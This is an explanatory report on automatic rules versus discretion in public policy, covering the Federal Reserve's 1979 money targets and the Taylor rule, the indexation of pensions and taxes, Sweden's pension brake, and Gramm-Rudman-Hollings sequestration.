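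This was very different from Friedman's computer. Barro saw no sign in the data that money growth had become notably steadier, although interest rates had never been so volatile. The federal funds rate averaged more than 17 per cent in April 1980, about 9 per cent in July and about 19 per cent the following January. Kliesen and Wheelock (2020), in *Managing a New Policy Framework*, also report considerable volatility in the money supply, along with two recessions and a sharp fall in inflation.

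### Did the method let officials disown high rates?

Several of the officials involved later said that it did. *The Reform of October 1979* (Lindsey, Orphanides and Rasche, 2005) collects their statements. Volcker wrote in 1992 that he would not have had support for deliberately raising short-term rates that much. Emmett Rice, another member, doubted that anyone on the committee would have voted for rates of 20 per cent. "I wouldn't call it a cover," he said, but he added that the procedure meant members were not directly responsible for interest rates. Teeters had known from the start that a low enough money target would drive rates up, and said the method "did let us step back a bit".

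People may give a neater account of their motives in hindsight, but records made at the time support these recollections. In January 1980 Volcker told the committee that when the federal funds rate moved unexpectedly, "we at least avoid making a concrete decision". Transcripts from 1981 to 1989 contain many references to the political cover that money targets provided. Most members did not know that the staff kept recordings of the meetings, so they had little reason to speak for the historical record.

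The other view is that the committee sincerely wanted to end inflation and had run out of gentler methods. *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation*, which also draws on the committee's minutes and transcripts, argues that political limits on the Federal Reserve eased after 1979 and that it then knowingly risked a recession. Volcker said publicly that unemployment might rise and that failing to deal with inflation would be worse. Charles Partee, who worried more than most about recessions, had another reason to support the change. The committee had been slow to cut rates in earlier downturns, and he hoped a money target would bring them down sooner. Rates did fall quickly in the spring of 1980.

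The two explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Staff research found that a reserves target and an interest-rate target, if used ideally, would control money about equally well. The staff preferred reserves because they expected officials who set the rate themselves to lose their nerve before raising it high enough. Volcker said years later, "I wanted to discipline ourselves." So avoiding an explicit decision was part of how the anti-inflation policy worked. Lindsey and colleagues, who had all worked for the Federal Reserve, list twelve reasons for the change, beginning with restoring public confidence in the institution and then restraining long-term inflation more firmly. But they also find it hard to avoid the conclusion that members wanted to obscure their responsibility for lost output and jobs.

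The episode also complicates Friedman's theory of self-interest. As he argued, officials who enjoy their importance can be expected to resist a rule in normal times, but the same self-interest can make a rule attractive when the necessary decision is very unpopular.

### Why the Federal Reserve dropped it

The committee stopped aiming for low money growth after the middle of 1982. That autumn it gave less weight to M1, its main measure of money (cash and checking deposits), and began to target the reserves that banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve, which gave it more influence over the federal funds rate. The committee needed no one's permission to abandon the earlier method because it had adopted that method by its own vote.

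By then the money supply had become a poor guide to spending. New rules allowed banks to pay interest on checking accounts, and people moved savings into them, so M1 grew while velocity fell. Sticking to the target would have required even tighter credit in a recession that took unemployment above 10 per cent. Penn Square Bank failed in July 1982, and Mexico ran out of money to pay its foreign debts in August. Members of both parties in Congress were also introducing bills to make the Federal Reserve keep inflation-adjusted interest rates within their historical range.

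In his 1984 talk, Friedman estimated that the new accounts and related changes had lowered velocity by about 11 per cent, and he adjusted his forecasts to allow for it. He still expected inflation of 6 to 8 per cent by the end of that year, but it was about 4 per cent. If Friedman could not tell how much money the economy needed, a computer expanding the money supply at a constant rate could not have corrected the error.

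Some of the secrecy outlasted the method. The committee did not begin to announce its interest-rate decisions straight after meetings until February 1994.

### The Taylor rule

In 1993 the Stanford economist John Taylor proposed a formula that sets the federal funds rate directly:

Rate = inflation + 0.5 × output gap + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2

All the figures are percentages. The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without straining its capacity, so a positive gap means the economy is overheating. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target. The final 2 is Taylor's estimate of the neutral real rate, the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy.

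With inflation of 3 per cent and an output gap of 1 per cent, the formula gives 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 6 per cent. If inflation rises by one percentage point, the interest rate rises by one and a half, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation. But nobody can observe the output gap. The table keeps inflation at 3 per cent and changes only the estimate of the gap.

| Estimated output gap | Prescribed rate |
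|---|---|
| +1% | 6.0% |
| 0% | 5.5% |
| −1% | 5.0% |
| −3% | 4.0% |

Two economists can therefore agree on the formula and the latest inflation figure and still recommend different rates, one 6 per cent and the other 4 per cent. The neutral rate is also an estimate, and if it is really 1 per cent, every recommended rate in the table falls by one percentage point.

Lindsey and colleagues put the Federal Reserve's own forecasts and output gap estimates from the late 1970s into Taylor's formula. From early 1976 to mid-1979, the formula prescribed a rate reasonably close to the one the committee set. Officials had overestimated what the economy could produce, so they saw idle capacity where there was none and predicted too little inflation. Following the formula exactly would not have produced much better results than the policy that failed, and following it after October 1979 would have ruled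 out the tightening that brought inflation down.

They also point out that Taylor changed what economists meant by a rule. Friedman meant a legal requirement, whereas Taylor's formula is a guideline that officials may overrule.

### Outcomes near and far from the rule

Economists have tested the formula by comparing periods of American history when the actual interest rate stayed close to it with periods when it did not. Some of these comparisons find that inflation and output were steadier when the rate stayed close, especially from the mid-1980s to about 2000. Friedman was also impressed by the later part of that period. In *An Interview with Milton Friedman*, he told Taylor that the Federal Reserve seemed to have installed a better thermostat in the 1990s. The committee was still deciding by judgement, though, not by an automatic rule.

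Such comparisons can't easily separate cause from effect. Officials have no need for unusual policy when the economy is calm, so the rate stays near the formula, whereas a banking crisis gives them good reason to depart from it. The result also depends on which estimates of the output gap are used. Policy in the late 1970s looks like a departure from the rule with today's estimates, but looks close to the rule with the estimates officials had at the time.

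Taylor and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, both applied a Taylor rule to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, but they disagreed about which measure of inflation to enter, a choice the formula left open. The Fed held its interest rate at 1 per cent from mid-2003 to mid-2004. Taylor argued that this was well below the rate his formula gave and helped to inflate the housing market. Bernanke replied that the formula's results were much closer to actual policy when it used forecasts of inflation instead of the latest figures.

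### The attempt to require a rule

In 2015 the House of Representatives passed the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act, or FORM Act, but it did not become law. The bill would have required the committee to send Congress the rule it was following soon after each meeting and explain any difference from a reference rule, Taylor's 1993 formula. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would have checked whether the committee had complied.

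Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, strongly opposed the bill. She argued that a simple rule would have kept interest rates too high after the financial crisis and left more people out of work. She also feared that reviews by an arm of Congress would expose each decision to short-term political pressure. Supporters replied that the bill let the committee choose its own rule and depart from it when conditions changed, as long as the committee explained what it was doing and why.

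Both sides had a point. The FORM Act would not have imposed an automatic rule by this report's definition, because the committee could still have set any rate it liked. But naming one formula in law would have put the burden of proof on anyone who departed from it, and a departure is often hardest to explain in a crisis.

An earlier reporting requirement suggests that the bill might have changed less than either side expected. In 1975 Congress passed a resolution that required the Federal Reserve to state its money targets a year ahead. Friedman complained that the Federal Reserve evaded the targets in two ways. It used several definitions of money, so it could shift from one to another. It also started each new target from wherever the money supply had ended up. If money grew by 8 per cent against a target of 5 per cent, the next year's 5 per cent began from the higher level, and the Federal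 Reserve never had to reverse the excess growth.

### The Federal Reserve's position in 2026

The Federal Reserve still publishes the comparison voluntarily. Its *Monetary Policy* (2026), part of the July report to Congress, sets out four formulas, which use unemployment in place of the output gap. If unemployment is one percentage point above its longer-run level, the Taylor rule lowers the prescribed rate by one point, while a version called the balanced approach lowers it by two. A third formula avoids estimates of the neutral rate and longer-run unemployment by starting from the previous quarter's interest rate, but research suggests that it often makes employment and inflation less stable.

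The fourth formula adjusts the standard Taylor rule for times when it prescribes rates lower than the committee can set. In the pandemic recession of 2020, the standard rule prescribed rates far below zero. The adjusted rule adds up the shortfall and keeps rates low for longer afterwards to compensate.

For the first quarter of 2026 the formulas prescribed rates a little above the actual range of 3.5 to 3.75 per cent. The Federal Reserve did not treat this as a reason to raise rates. It says simple rules leave out much of what the committee considers, and that practical considerations make it undesirable "at present" to follow any single rule strictly.

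Kevin Warsh became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026 and, the Miami Herald (2026) reported, began an ambitious reform of how it makes and communicates policy. In his August speech *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) refused to commit to an explicit reaction function, a statement of how interest rates would respond to new data. He said he wished economists understood the economy well enough to rely on something like a Taylor rule, but that they did not, "at least not yet". He promised "more robust rules to guide policy decisions" and argued that the central bank should pay attention to money again.

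Warsh also wants to give less guidance about future rates, because near-promises limit the committee's freedom when it sets them. This argument for discretion conflicts with the case for commitment that economists draw from time inconsistency. Warsh would still commit the Federal Reserve to a goal, but leave it free to choose how to reach it. He calls the 2 per cent inflation target "firm" and "fixed", and says the public can judge the Federal Reserve by whether it delivers.

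Critics doubt that this is enough. OMFIF's *Jackson Hole 2026* (2026), a commentary from a forum that follows central banks, objects that Warsh tells investors to watch the economy instead of the Federal Reserve without telling them the rules of the game. He wants the central bank to learn more from market prices, but those prices partly reflect guesses about what the bank will do. In *Warsh has deeper problems than a rocky start at the Fed*, Dudley (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, welcomes the end of routine guidance but rejects "outsourcing monetary policy to financial markets".

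Warsh has set up five task forces to review how the Federal Reserve works, including its communications and the data used in policy rules. He appointed the members himself, according to *Les cinq travaux de Warsh* (2026), an analysis by the French research institute OFCE. The task forces had not yet reached their conclusions when OFCE published it in November.

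## Benefits and taxes that adjust themselves

Federal Reserve officials used a money target partly to distance themselves from painful interest rates, but American legislators in the 1970s gave up a decision that voters liked. For years they had raised Social Security pensions by vote, often shortly before an election, which gave them a chance to take credit for the increase. They replaced those votes with indexation, meaning automatic adjustments that follow inflation or another statistic. By 1988, programmes with indexing provisions made up more than a third of the federal budget, the political scientist Kent Weaver reports in *Automatic Government* (1988).

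In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argues that politicians worry more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters have a "negativity bias" and react more strongly to losses than to gains. A legislator who must vote on pensions every year can anger pensioners with a small increase or taxpayers with a large one. Indexation keeps the question off the agenda. The bias may be weaker in elections than Weaver supposed, since governments that expand benefits seem to gain about as much support as governments that cut them lose.

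Legislators may have had at least three other motives. They may have wanted to control costs, expecting a formula to be cheaper than repeated election-year increases. They may have thought it unfair for inflation to reduce the value of a pension. Or each party may have feared that the other would outbid it. *Social Security on Auto-Pilot* (Bosworth and Weaver, 2011) notes that indexation reduced the risk of "bidding wars" for older voters.

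### The 1972 law

Congress raised Social Security benefits by 15 per cent in 1970, 10 per cent in 1971 and 20 per cent in 1972, a combined 52 per cent that far exceeded the rise in prices. President Nixon had proposed in 1969 that benefits rise automatically with prices. Many Republicans supported the idea as a way to stop the parties competing to offer larger increases, a contest the Democratic majority usually won. Wilbur Mills, the Democrat whose House committee wrote Social Security law, had resisted handing the decision to an automatic rule. In 1972, while seeking his party's presidential nomination, he sponsored the 20 per cent increase. Congress attached it, along with indexation from 1975, to a bill raising the federal debt limit. The larger cheques arrived in October, a month before the election.

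Legislators gave up credit for future increases only after taking credit for a final large increase of 20 per cent, and they indexed benefits from that higher level. Anyone who cared mainly about cost would have opposed that increase, although the people who wanted savings were not always the people who wanted the increase. Fear of being outbid fits the episode better than concern about cost, but it is hard to separate from blame avoidance, because a party that votes for the smaller increase takes the blame for it.

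Fairness is a weaker explanation for indexing, because Congress did not index the minimum wage when it indexed pensions, even though inflation shrinks both. Congressional pay gives Weaver's theory stronger support. Under a 1975 law, members' salaries rise with other federal pay, so members do not have to vote to raise their own. They have often voted to refuse the increase, since refusing it is popular.

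### Counting inflation twice

The 1972 formula set a pension as a percentage of the worker's average monthly wage. To keep pensions in line with prices, the law raised the percentage by the rate of inflation. This worked for people who had already retired, because their average wage no longer changed. But the same percentage applied to people still at work, whose wages were already rising with inflation.

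Suppose the percentage is 40 and the average wage is $500 a month. Prices and wages then both rise by 10 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage in the formula | 40% | 44% |
| Pension of someone already retired | $200 | $220 |
| Average wage of someone about to retire | $500 | $550 |
| Pension of someone about to retire | $200 | $242 |

The new retiree's pension is 21 per cent higher than it would have been a year earlier, although prices rose by only 10 per cent. After ten such years, people would receive more in retirement than they had earned at work. The real formula raised pensions more slowly, because it averaged wages over many years and applied lower percentages to higher earnings. These features would roughly have offset the error under the low inflation and steady wage growth that forecasters had assumed, but inflation reached 11 per cent in 1974.

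Congress repaired the formula in 1977 by separating the two calculations. Social Security now adjusts a worker's past earnings for the growth of average wages and applies fixed percentages to the result: 90 per cent of the first slice of earnings, 32 per cent of the next and 15 per cent of the rest. It adjusts the pension for prices only after the pension has started. In the example, the percentage would stay at 40 for new retirees, who would receive $220, the same as people already retired.

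The repair gave people born from 1917 onwards lower pensions than slightly older people with similar careers. Those born in the first few years after the cut-off became known as "notch babies" and campaigned for compensation into the 1990s without success. Indexation was supposed to spare Congress such quarrels, but Congress had to vote to correct the formula, and that vote left an identifiable group worse off.

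The 1977 formula also shows that there is more than one way to keep a pension "the same". *The More It Changes, the More It Stays the Same* (Shaviro, 2017) argues that it can be surprisingly hard to identify the policy that indexing is meant to preserve. If prices rise by 20 per cent and wages by 40 per cent, a pension of $1,000 must rise to $1,200 to buy the same goods, and to $1,400 to keep its place relative to wages. Congress used wages to calculate new pensions and prices to adjust pensions already in payment.

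### Delaying an increase

By 1982 the retirement fund was on course to run out of money by July 1983. A bipartisan commission under the economist Alan Greenspan helped both parties accept a rescue, which included moving the July 1983 benefit increase to January 1984, and increases have come in January ever since. For a pensioner on $500 a month, delaying a 4 per cent increase by six months costs $120, and the loss recurs with each later increase. Congress could call this a delay, although it permanently reduced what pensioners received. Congress also raised the retirement age, but the first rise did not take effect until 2000.

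The 1983 rescue of Social Security included a weak automatic safeguard, which Weaver (2011) describes in *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs*. If the main trust fund falls below 20 per cent of a year's spending, pensions rise with wages or prices, whichever has grown less. This would save little, and by then a crisis would already be close. Kamin (2017) notes in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad* that the rescue was meant to keep the system solvent for at least 75 years, but the forecasts behind it proved too optimistic. By 2017 the system had less than twenty years of solvency left, and Congress had not responded.

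Indexation makes it harder for governments to save money. As Weaver (1999) notes in *The Politics of Pension Reform in Canada and the United States*, a government can cut an unindexed benefit by letting inflation erode it. Somebody has to propose cutting an indexed benefit.

Legislators have been more willing to override the rule in pensioners' favour. The 1972 law raised benefits only if inflation exceeded 3 per cent, and in 1986 inflation looked likely to fall short. The Heritage Foundation's *The Social Security "COLA"* (1986) complained that many members of Congress wanted to raise benefits anyway, and urged the elderly to "play by the rules". Congress abolished the threshold later that year, and pensioners received a 1.3 per cent increase.

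### Income tax brackets

An income tax with higher rates on higher incomes takes a growing share of people's pay during inflation, even if their pay buys no more than before. Suppose the rate is 20 per cent up to $20,000 and 30 per cent above that. Someone earning $20,000 pays $4,000. If prices and pay both rise by 10 per cent, the same person earns $22,000 and pays $4,600, or 20.9 per cent of income. Indexation raises the threshold to $22,000 and cuts the tax to $4,400, which is again 20 per cent of income.

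Congress enacted this change in 1981, to begin in 1985, and it is hard to explain as blame avoidance. Without indexation, inflation raised revenue with no vote, and legislators could occasionally return some of the money and call it a tax cut. Politicians who wanted only to escape blame would have kept that arrangement. Many conservatives supported indexation because they wanted to stop inflation from financing a larger government, so they were trying to bind later Congresses. Weaver's theory better explains the automatic rise in the ceiling on earnings subject to Social Security tax, which makes high earners pay more each year without a vote to raise taxes.

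In Britain, a 1977 law required tax allowances to rise with prices unless Parliament decided otherwise. Margaret Thatcher's government used this override in 1981 to freeze the allowances during high inflation. Zohlnhöfer, in *The Politics of Budget Consolidation in Britain and Germany*, quotes a report that insiders were "amazed how many people were fooled" into thinking taxes had not gone up. The government also caused little controversy when it began raising most benefits in line with prices alone, instead of with prices or wages, whichever rose faster. Indexation can therefore help politicians hide a cut as well as avoid one, because few voters follow changes to a formula.

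### Taxes and benefits in a recession

Some parts of the budget respond to a recession without any indexation. Suppose a worker earns $4,000 a month, pays $800 in tax and takes home $3,200. The worker then loses the job and receives $1,600 a month in unemployment benefit, which for simplicity is untaxed. Earnings have fallen by $4,000, but income after tax and benefits has fallen by only $1,600, because lower tax and the new benefit make up the other $2,400. Across a whole economy, this supports spending in a slump and restrains it in a boom. Economists call these taxes and benefits automatic stabilizers.

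The Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of Automatic Stabilizers on the Federal Budget* estimates how much the stabilizers change the deficit. Its figures, based on projections from June 2024, cover taxes, unemployment insurance, food assistance and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. From 1974 to 2023 the stabilizers added an average of 0.4 per cent of potential GDP (what the economy could sustainably produce) to the yearly deficit, mainly because of seven recessions. In 2024 the economy was running above its potential, so they were expected to reduce the deficit by $124 billion, also 0.4 per cent of potential GDP. The office projected that they would add an average of $56 billion a year from 2028 to 2034. The figures don't measure how many jobs the stabilizers save.

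The stabilizing effect of these programmes was mostly a by-product. Congress created unemployment insurance in 1935 to support people who had lost their jobs, and it taxes incomes to raise money. It was not handing over a general power over recessions that it already held. But governments do choose whether to let the stabilizers work. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's government raised taxes during the recession of the early 1980s. In the next recession, John Major's government let tax receipts fall and benefit spending rise, and borrowing grew from almost nothing in 1990–91 to £36.6 billion two years later.

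### Proposals for automatic stimulus

Stabilizers offset only part of the income lost in a recession, and the Congressional Budget Office notes that lawmakers have often voted for extra help. Some economists want to write part of that help into law beforehand. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then at the Federal Reserve, proposed automatic payments to individuals, worth 0.7 per cent of GDP in the first year. The government would send the money when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months was at least half a percentage point above the lowest three-month average in the previous year.

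Kamin makes a similar case for automatic adjustment in general. Congress tends to act in bursts and then leave laws alone while conditions change, whereas a formula can respond quickly and predictably. But a formula cannot respond to anything left out of it. For example, Sahm's trigger was met in July 2024, when average unemployment reached 4.13 per cent, 0.53 points above its low of 3.6 per cent. The economy was still growing, however, and Sahm said it was not in recession. Part of the increase came from new workers looking for jobs. If the proposal had been law, the government would have sent out stimulus money that was probably unnecessary.

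Congress has one explicit trigger of this kind, a federal–state programme that since 1970 has extended unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high and has risen. The programme switches off when unemployment stops rising, even if the rate is still high, and Congress has passed separate extensions in every major recession since. During the pandemic several Democrats proposed tying extra benefits to the unemployment rate, but Congress set expiry dates and had to vote each time to renew them.

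The budget process is one obstacle, because a permanent trigger's expected cost counts against the bill now, while Congress can later treat a one-off package as an emergency and avoid finding savings to pay for it. Politicians also gain from sending the money themselves. President Trump's name appeared on stimulus cheques in 2020, and Democrats campaigned in Georgia's Senate elections that winter on a promise of larger payments. This is consistent with Weaver's theory. Legislators risked blame for withholding pension increases because pensioners had come to expect them by the 1970s, but they get credit for sending stimulus cheques, which few people expect.

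### Sweden's pension brake

Politicians find it much easier to let a formula raise pensions than to let one cut them. Sweden accepted the possibility of cuts when it rebuilt its pension system in the 1990s. Its main state pension depends on contributions over a whole working life, and the contribution rate is fixed, so pensions must adjust if money runs short.

The trigger is the balance ratio, the system's assets divided by what it owes. The assets are a buffer fund of investments and the estimated value of future contributions. To estimate the latter, officials multiply a year's contributions by the average time between paying in a krona and drawing it out, about 31 years. Pensionsmyndigheten's *Orange rapport 2025*, the pension agency's annual accounts, gives these figures for the end of 2025:

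Balance ratio = (2,234 + 11,370) / 11,859 = 1.147

Sweden's pension system has a rule that Swedes call the brake. If the ratio of the system's assets to its liabilities falls below 1, meaning it owes more than it has, officials multiply the normal pension adjustment by that ratio.

Pensions normally rise by 1.6 percentage points less than average incomes, because each pension starts at a higher level that already assumes 1.6 per cent growth. If incomes rise by 3 per cent, pensions rise by about 1.4 per cent. With a ratio of 0.97, the original brake would turn this rise into a cut of about 1.7 per cent without any minister having to propose it.

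Weaver calls the reform "a masterpiece of political blame-avoidance". It was so complicated that voters could hardly tell how much they might lose, and opponents struggled to explain it. Its supporters tried to replace the word "brake" with "automatic balancing mechanism". Five parties, including the Social Democrats and their main rivals, had negotiated the reform, so none could easily attack the others over the cuts.

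The 2008 financial crisis cut the value of the buffer funds by 194 billion kronor, more than 21 per cent. The brake was due to reduce pensions by 3.28 per cent in 2010, an election year. A former Social Democratic finance minister proposed putting 200 billion kronor of public money into the system, and asked whether the five parties were ready to face 1.6 million pensioners at the polls. The parties' joint pension group refused to add money, but agreed to use the funds' average value over three years, which raised the ratio for 2010 from 0.967 to 0.983. This nearly halved the brake's effect that year but left more of the adjustment for later.

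Pensions still fell, by 3 per cent in 2010 and 4.3 per cent in 2011, partly because incomes had grown so little. The government reduced the loss to pensioners by cutting their income tax. In 2015 parliament weakened the brake again, so that only a third of any shortfall now affects pensions in a given year. In the example above, a ratio of 0.97 would now count as 0.99, and pensions would rise by about 0.4 per cent instead of falling.

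Weaver and Willén (2014), in *The Swedish pension system after twenty years*, conclude that the reform can last with enough political support but has been affected by electoral pressure against visible cuts. That seems right, since politicians changed the formula just as it was about to cut pensions, but still allowed two years of real cuts and kept the principle that pensions must fit the system's resources.

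Germany's parties did less to protect their formula. In 1997, Helmut Kohl's government passed a law without the Social Democrats' support to lower pensions automatically as people lived longer. The Social Democrats abolished it after winning the 1998 election, but later introduced a similar device called the "sustainability factor". In 2008, with an election due the next year, a coalition of the two largest parties suspended another part of the pension formula, so pensions rose by 1.1 per cent instead of 0.46 per cent.

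In Canada the dispute was about the forecast that triggers the rule. Under a 1997 law, if forecasts show a long-term shortfall and ministers cannot agree on a remedy, contributions rise and pensions stop rising with inflation for three years. Shortly before the first forecast was due, the government dismissed the chief actuary, Bernard Dussault. He said finance officials had pressed him to change his assumptions after early estimates pointed to a small increase in contributions. The government denied any connection. A consultant finished the forecast and found a slight surplus, so the rule did not apply. According to Weaver's 2011 study, later forecasts caused no such controversy, and politicians had yet to face an automatic cut.

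Sweden's pension system has since built up a surplus. A higher pension age, more contributors and growing investments have strengthened it, Pensionsmyndigheten (2026) reports. The buffer funds would have had to lose about 89 per cent of their value at the start of 2025 to trigger the brake, according to European Pensions' *75-year projections confirm long-term financial stability of Swedish income pension system*. In June 2026, three months before an election, parliament added an "accelerator". IPE, a pensions magazine, reports that it makes a surplus available for distribution when the ratio exceeds 1.15 and pays out a third of it each year. No member submitted a motion against the bill, and the parties agreed on a formula instead of competing over how much of the surplus to promise pensioners. The rules first apply in 2027, but that year's ratio is 1.1472, just below the threshold.

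## Automatic spending cuts and debt limits

Legislators who index pensions want a formula to spare them a vote, but the rule that the United States Congress adopted in 1985 was meant to push members into acting. Unless they agreed on a smaller deficit, it would cut spending automatically, in a way that few of them would have chosen. Kamin distinguishes mechanisms that adjust policy by themselves from "alarm-bell" mechanisms, which prompt Congress to act. The 1985 rule was an alarm-bell mechanism that used automatic cuts as a penalty, and its sponsors hoped the cuts would never take effect.

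### The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act

The federal deficit for 1985 was $212 billion, or 5.1 per cent of GDP. President Reagan wanted to spend more on defence and less on domestic programmes. House Democrats opposed this, and the Republican Senate thought his proposed deficit was too high. That autumn Congress had to raise the legal limit on federal debt so that the Treasury could keep borrowing. Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings attached to that bill a plan to balance the budget within six years. Rudman called it "a bad idea whose time has come", according to Reason's *Revive Gramm-Rudmann*.

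The Act set a maximum deficit of $171.9 billion for fiscal year 1986 and $144 billion for 1987, then lowered the limit by $36 billion a year until it reached zero in 1991. It did not itself cut any programme or raise any tax. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) sets out the yearly procedure, which ran as follows for a fiscal year beginning on 1 October.

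1. In August the President's Office of Management and Budget and the Congressional Budget Office each forecast the deficit under existing law, and they averaged their figures.
2. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, reviewed the forecasts and reported the cuts needed to reach the target.
3. If the forecast exceeded the target by more than $10 billion, the President had to order those cuts, provisionally from 1 October.
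4. Congress could still pass savings of its own. If it did not save enough, the cuts became final on 15 October.

Half of the automatic cuts, which budget officials call sequestration, had to come from defence and half from other programmes, so that both parties would have something to lose. The Act had an escape clause that let Congress suspend the targets in a war or a recession. Gramm wanted the threat of cuts to force a compromise, and said years later that "it was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester".

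### An overshoot of $20 billion

Suppose the forecast deficit for 1987 was $164 billion, $20 billion above the target. With the $10 billion margin, Congress could avoid the automatic cuts by saving $10 billion. If it saved less, the President had to eliminate all of the remaining excess over the target. The table shows a $20 billion cut, calculated from figures that Penner (1986), the director of the Congressional Budget Office, gave to Congress in September 1986.

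| | Defence | Other programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Saving required | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Saved under special rules | $0.2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Left to save by a uniform cut | $9.8 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Spending open to that cut | $169.0 billion | $107.7 billion |
| Percentage cut | 5.8% | 7.8% |

The special rules withheld cost-of-living increases from some federal pensioners and allowed only small cuts to Medicare, the health programme for older people. Total federal spending was about $990 billion, so an equal cut to everything would have been only 2 per cent. But Congress had exempted Social Security, food stamps, veterans' pensions and much else, which left about 40 per cent of spending subject to the cuts. The exemptions also weakened the threat, because people who cared mainly about an exempt programme had little to lose if negotiations failed. A programme that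 Congress had already trimmed could be cut again because spending elsewhere had grown.

The size of the cut depended heavily on the forecast. For 1987, the President's budget office expected a deficit of $156.2 billion and the Congressional Budget Office expected $170.6 billion. The first figure alone would have led to cuts of 3.6 per cent in defence and 4.3 per cent elsewhere, while the second would have led to cuts of 7.5 and 10.9 per cent. The average of the two forecasts was $19.4 billion over the target. Congress then passed enough savings to bring the forecast below $154 billion, the level that would have triggered the cuts.

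### The official who triggered the cuts

Congressman Mike Synar, who had voted against the Act, challenged it in court within hours of Reagan signing it. The President had to follow the Comptroller General's report exactly, but only Congress could remove the Comptroller General. The House had wanted this arrangement because it suspected the President's budget office of favouring the President. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the arrangement by seven votes to two in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). The majority opinion held that Congress may not keep the power to remove an official who carries out the laws, because Congress would then control how those laws are carried out.

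Defenders of the Act argued that the Comptroller General's duties were essentially "ministerial and mechanical". The Court disagreed, because the Comptroller General had to judge facts that affected the size of the cuts and interpret the Act to decide which calculations it required. In the first round, in January 1986, the General Accounting Office, which the Comptroller General headed, had changed the treatment of several accounts, but this did not alter the overall cuts of 4.9 per cent in defence and 4.3 per cent elsewhere. The rule was automatic for the President, who could not change the figures, but producing them still required judgement.

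Congress had expected a legal challenge and had included a backup procedure in the Act, under which the cuts took effect only if Congress voted for them and the President signed. It used this procedure to confirm the 1986 cuts of $11.7 billion. But the need for a new vote meant that the cuts put little pressure on legislators who could not agree, so in 1987 Congress gave the director of the President's budget office the power to trigger them. It also postponed the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993 and raised the 1988 deficit target from $108 billion to $144 billion.

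### Targets and results

The deficit exceeded the target every year the Act was enforced. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*.

| Fiscal year | Target in 1985 Act | Target after 1987 | Actual deficit | Cuts first ordered | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 221.2 | 11.7 | Kept |
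| 1987 | 144 | – | about 150 | None | – |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155.1 | 20.0 | Cancelled after a budget deal |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | about 153 | None | – |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 220.4 | 16.1 | Reduced to 4.6 |

A forecast triggered the cuts, and no further cuts followed if the forecast turned out to be wrong. In October 1989 the President's budget office predicted a deficit of $116.1 billion for 1990, little more than half the eventual figure. Once the October deadline had passed, Congress could also add to that year's deficit without setting off any cuts. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Become Masters of Illusion When It Comes to Gramm-Rudman Law* (1989) reports that officials took advantage of this by moving a Pentagon payday from 1 October to 29 September and paying farmers early. These changes shifted $4 billion from the 1990 deficit to the 1989 deficit, which no longer counted. Congress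 also kept $30 billion of the cost of rescuing failed savings banks out of the calculation. Politicians could then avoid blame by pointing to the targets they had met on paper, and Hollings complained that they were using the Act "as a shield to hide behind".

Mitchell (1990), in *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, argued that the Act had nevertheless worked. Federal spending had grown by 1.4 per cent a year after inflation since 1985, compared with 4 per cent in the previous five years. Reischauer (1990), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, was more cautious. The deficit had fallen from 5.3 per cent of national product in 1986 to 2.9 per cent in 1989, but growing Social Security surpluses explained much of this, and Congress had turned against larger defence budgets before it passed the Act. Reischauer thought the Act had mainly discouraged new spending programmes, which is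 believable but more modest than the balanced budget its sponsors had promised.

The threat of automatic cuts also weakened as the politics changed. The Reagan administration wanted a much larger military and was alarmed at losing defence money, but by 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration was itself proposing defence cuts. In October 1989 Bush's budget director, Richard Darman, said the automatic cuts might be "the best available alternative", since the savings in Congress's own bill were largely illusory.

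The forecast deficit for 1991 was $147.3 billion against a target of $64 billion, which would have required cutting defence by 34.7 per cent and other eligible programmes by 31.6 per cent. No one wanted cuts that large, so Bush and congressional leaders agreed instead to reduce deficits by about $500 billion over five years. The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 replaced the deficit targets with limits on the spending that Congress approves each year and a pay-as-you-go rule, which required Congress to offset any new tax cuts or benefit increases. Under the old targets, a recession or a banking crisis could trigger cuts even if Congress had done nothing, while the new rules applied only to Congress's own tax and spending decisions.

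### The cuts of 2013

In 2011 another dispute over the federal debt limit led to another threat of automatic cuts. The Budget Control Act capped annual spending for ten years and set up a joint committee of Congress, with equal numbers from each party, to find at least $1.5 trillion in further savings. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of savings, automatic cuts would make up the difference. The committee failed, so the automatic process had to cover the full $1.2 trillion. Lower interest payments were assumed to provide 18 per cent of that, which left officials to cut $984 billion over nine years, or about $109 billion a year, half of it from defence.

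Both parties had called the cuts unacceptable, but they could not agree on a replacement. Republicans opposed higher taxes, and Democrats would not accept a plan without them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* explains that Congress postponed the cuts from January to March 2013 and cancelled the first two months' worth. The remaining $85 billion in cuts then took effect. Most defence programmes lost 7.8 per cent of their funding, and most other programmes that depend on annual votes lost 5 per cent. Social Security and Medicaid lost nothing, and the Act limited Medicare cuts to 2 per cent.

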